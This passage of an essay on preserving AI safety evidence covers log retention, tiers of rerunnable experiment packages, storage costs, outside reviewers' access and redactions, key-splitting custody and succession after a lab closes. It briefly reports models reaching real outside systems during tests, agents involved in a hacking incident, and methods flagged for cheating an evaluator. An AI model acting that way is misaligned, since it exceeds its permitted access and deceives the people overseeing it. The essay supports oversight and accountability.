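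Six months is too short for logs that may contain evidence of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 trajectories for cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems during tests. The search missed some files that contained an incident from January. Anthropic's staff found them in August while assembling material for an outside evaluator. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, those files would already have been gone. After this discovery, staff searched about 481 million trajectories and found no other case as serious.

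### Three levels of keeping

The levels below combine these rules with the evidence on decay, and no standards body has adopted them. Each level includes everything in the one above it in the table.

| Level | What it contains | Checks it supports | Results that deserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Readable record | Paper, code, frozen description, saved outputs, scores, logs, trajectory and a list of software versions | Reading the record; recomputing the figures | Every result, including failed runs |
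| 2. Package that can be rerun | Data, models, dependencies, container image, recipe and sources, with a tolerance and a passed deposit test | Rerunning the original code; reimplementing the method on the same data | Results that support a decision to deploy a model; metrics, datasets and code that other studies reuse; a random sample of the rest |
| 3. Package that somebody reruns on a schedule | A yearly test on an old and a new machine, a named person responsible, and a log of repairs | The same checks, with recent evidence that they still work | Results behind a current safety assessment; metrics in current use |

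A formal proof fits the same scheme. Its exported proof term and checkers belong at level 2, and at level 3 someone rechecks the proof each year with newer checkers.

The archive should record the level a package has actually reached, since the intended level may be unattainable. For example, an experiment that called a hosted model is partly at level 1 once the model is retired, whatever else the package contains. If a level 3 package fails its yearly test and nobody can repair it, the keeper should move it down and say why, so that anyone relying on the result knows the evidence has weakened.

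Moving a package to a higher level is much harder. Suppose a safety assessment in 2029 relies on a minor experiment from 2026 that has only a readable record. Some of the experiment's dependencies may have disappeared by then, so an agent might have to rewrite part of the code. Whoever writes the assessment should bring each package it relies on up to level 3 before the decision. From the start, the laboratory should also store anything irreplaceable that is cheap to keep, even for results that seem unimportant.

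Anthropic's safety reports would be a natural place to apply this. The argument in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. With a list of the packages behind each claim, an archivist could tell which results belong at level 3.

### The cost of keeping 1,601 models

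Trained models are usually the largest files in a package, so they are the obvious ones to delete. If each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study left a model with about 3 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, each model would take up about 6 GB and all of them about 9.6 TB.

Amazon's long-standing US list prices for storage are about $23 per terabyte per month for immediately available files and about $1 for its cheapest archive, where retrieval takes hours. The table uses these rates for a single copy.

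| What someone keeps | Size | Yearly cost, available at once | Yearly cost, cheapest archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,601 models | 9.6 TB | $2,650 | $115 |
| The ten winning models | 60 GB | $17 | Less than $1 |

Instead of storing the other 1,591 models, researchers could keep the code, data, random seeds and untrained models, and retrain a model when somebody needs it. Retraining takes about half an hour per model on one GPU. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, that comes to $1.50, which would pay to store the model for about 21 years in the cheapest archive, or for less than a year in the more expensive fast storage. Retraining therefore saves money compared with fast storage, but very little compared with the archive.

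A retrained model also isn't the original, and on a newer GPU it may score differently even with the same seed. If somebody invents a better test for deception in 2031, running it on retrained models would show how well the methods work, but not whether the 2026 models had deceived the evaluator. Checking that requires the original weights of the losing models as well as the winners, because none of the methods flagged for cheating won.

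For small models, it makes sense to keep everything. Two copies in the cheapest archive cost about $230 a year, and retrieving one full copy would add roughly $1,000 in fees. But if each model had a trillion parameters, the collection would take up 3.2 petabytes, and one copy would cost about $38,000 a year in the archive or $880,000 on the faster service. At that size, a laboratory could reasonably keep only the winners, the flagged models and a random sample, along with what it needs to recreate the rest.

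Container images can take up more space than the models if every package stores its own image. At 10 GB each, the images would fill 16 TB. But the methods in one study mostly share an environment, so the archive can store the image once and give its hash in each package.

Human time costs far more than disks. Muttakin and colleagues needed six and a half hours per package. At that rate, testing all 1,601 packages once a year would take about 10,400 hours, or more than five years of one person's work, while testing only the ten winners would take 65 hours. Packages that have already passed a deposit test should be quicker to test, and programs can do much of the work, but level 3 will still have to be reserved for a small minority of results.

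### What outside reviewers could see

Even a well-kept archive helps only the people who can open it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had the internal version of the report when they wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

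The withheld examples changed how long anyone should rely on the overall verdict, though not the verdict itself. As the models improve, their limited capability stops being a reason for confidence, and the argument depends more on monitoring. Someone who read only the public report would have thought monitoring supported the verdict more strongly than the reviewers thought it did.

Even the reviewers saw very little by the standard of the three levels. They worked from the report alone, so they could not open the trajectories behind the examples to check whether the examples were typical. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

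METR had better access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI had not yet sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of two, while the private version called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

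Anthropic could redact unpublished information from the November review, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in the assessment METR published alongside the review, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public therefore knows that important evidence is missing, but has to trust METR's reading of it.

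METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, similarly states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. An archival standard could require such a statement for every redacted safety document, together with a timestamped hash of the full version. A court or regulator that obtains the full version in 2031 could then confirm that it is the text the reviewers read. California's frontier AI law already sets a minimum for the documents it requires developers to publish. A developer that redacts one must keep the unredacted information for five years.

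### Who should hold the archive

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. SE Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

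Revocation is a serious concern for an archive, even if METR's judgement is entirely sound. Access to a laboratory's systems ends with the agreement, and is useless if the laboratory has already deleted the files. An outsider who holds a copy avoids both problems. However, company staff can look for material that nobody thought to deposit. Anthropic's missing trajectories came to light only because someone was gathering files for METR.

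Custodians also need complete deposits. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts, but they made their major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. It would be better for the software that runs the agents to deposit every trajectory automatically than for the laboratory to choose which to send after an incident.

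Organisations have good reasons not to send everything to an outsider. Trajectories can reveal unreleased models and valuable training methods. Each extra copy of a frontier model's weights gives thieves another target, although this hardly matters for small models trained from public ones. Logs may contain personal data. European law lets organisations keep such data longer for research or archiving, but only with safeguards. Some records are dangerous in themselves, such as working cyberattacks or a model's answers to questions about biological weapons.

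Most of these objections are to open access, not to outside custody. The "open" in OAIS refers to how people develop the standard, and ISO says it does not imply unrestricted access. A laboratory could publish the hashes, software lists, scores and levels, and give an outside archive an encrypted copy of the rest. Material that could help someone build a weapon should go only to an institution equipped to protect it, even if this means fewer copies.

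The laboratory would have the same control as before if it alone held the key. A technique called secret sharing avoids this by splitting the key into, say, five parts, any three of which are enough to reconstruct it. Fewer than three reveal nothing. The laboratory, an evaluator, a government institute, a university and a law firm could each hold one. Suppose that each has a 10 percent chance of losing its part within ten years, independently of the others. The key survives if at least three parts do, with probability

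10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

The chance of losing the key is then about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single holder. A leak is also less likely. If each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of being willing to leak the files, the chance that three or more are willing is about 0.1 percent. The 10 and 5 percent rates are invented, and holders in one country would not be independent, because they would face the same legal pressure.

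The archive can confirm that an encrypted file is intact, but it cannot run the package inside. The deposit test therefore has to come before encryption, and the yearly tests at level 3 have to take place where opening the files is allowed. The laboratory could run the yearly tests on its own machines, with an outside evaluator choosing the packages and watching the results.

The agreement should also state who may request access to the files. Regulators with legal powers and evaluators working on a current safety assessment have the strongest claim to it. They should give a written reason, and the archive should log each request. The laboratory should be able to ask for particular details to be protected, but if it can refuse access altogether, the outside copy protects the evidence only against accidental loss.

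### If the laboratory closes

Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights does not cover what happens after the company closes. Under the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice, if a test facility goes out of business and has no legal successor, its archive goes to the sponsor who commissioned the study. AI laboratories usually commission their own research, so there may be no separate sponsor to receive the archive. Article 18 of the EU AI Act leaves each member state to decide how a bankrupt provider's documentation will stay available, and it covers only high-risk systems.

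The laboratory has to choose a successor while it is still in business. If it goes bankrupt, its creditors may want to sell its models and data, and an archive without clear rights could be unable to copy or open what it holds. CCSDS recommends a legally valid agreement that either transfers the intellectual property or states exactly what the archive may do with it. For AI research, the agreement should let the archive run the code and models and convert files to newer formats.

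The laboratory should also pay in advance. At the rates above, storing two copies of all 1,601 models for ten years costs about $2,300, and the staff who look after them will cost much more. The agreement could take effect automatically if the laboratory closes, or if it misses a scheduled deposit or test and doesn't correct this within a few months.

People may keep using a model after its developer closes, because another company has bought the model or because anyone can download the weights. A buyer should also take over the level 3 packages and their yearly tests. If the weights are public, nobody automatically inherits this duty, so before releasing the weights, the developer should arrange for an outside archive to continue the tests.
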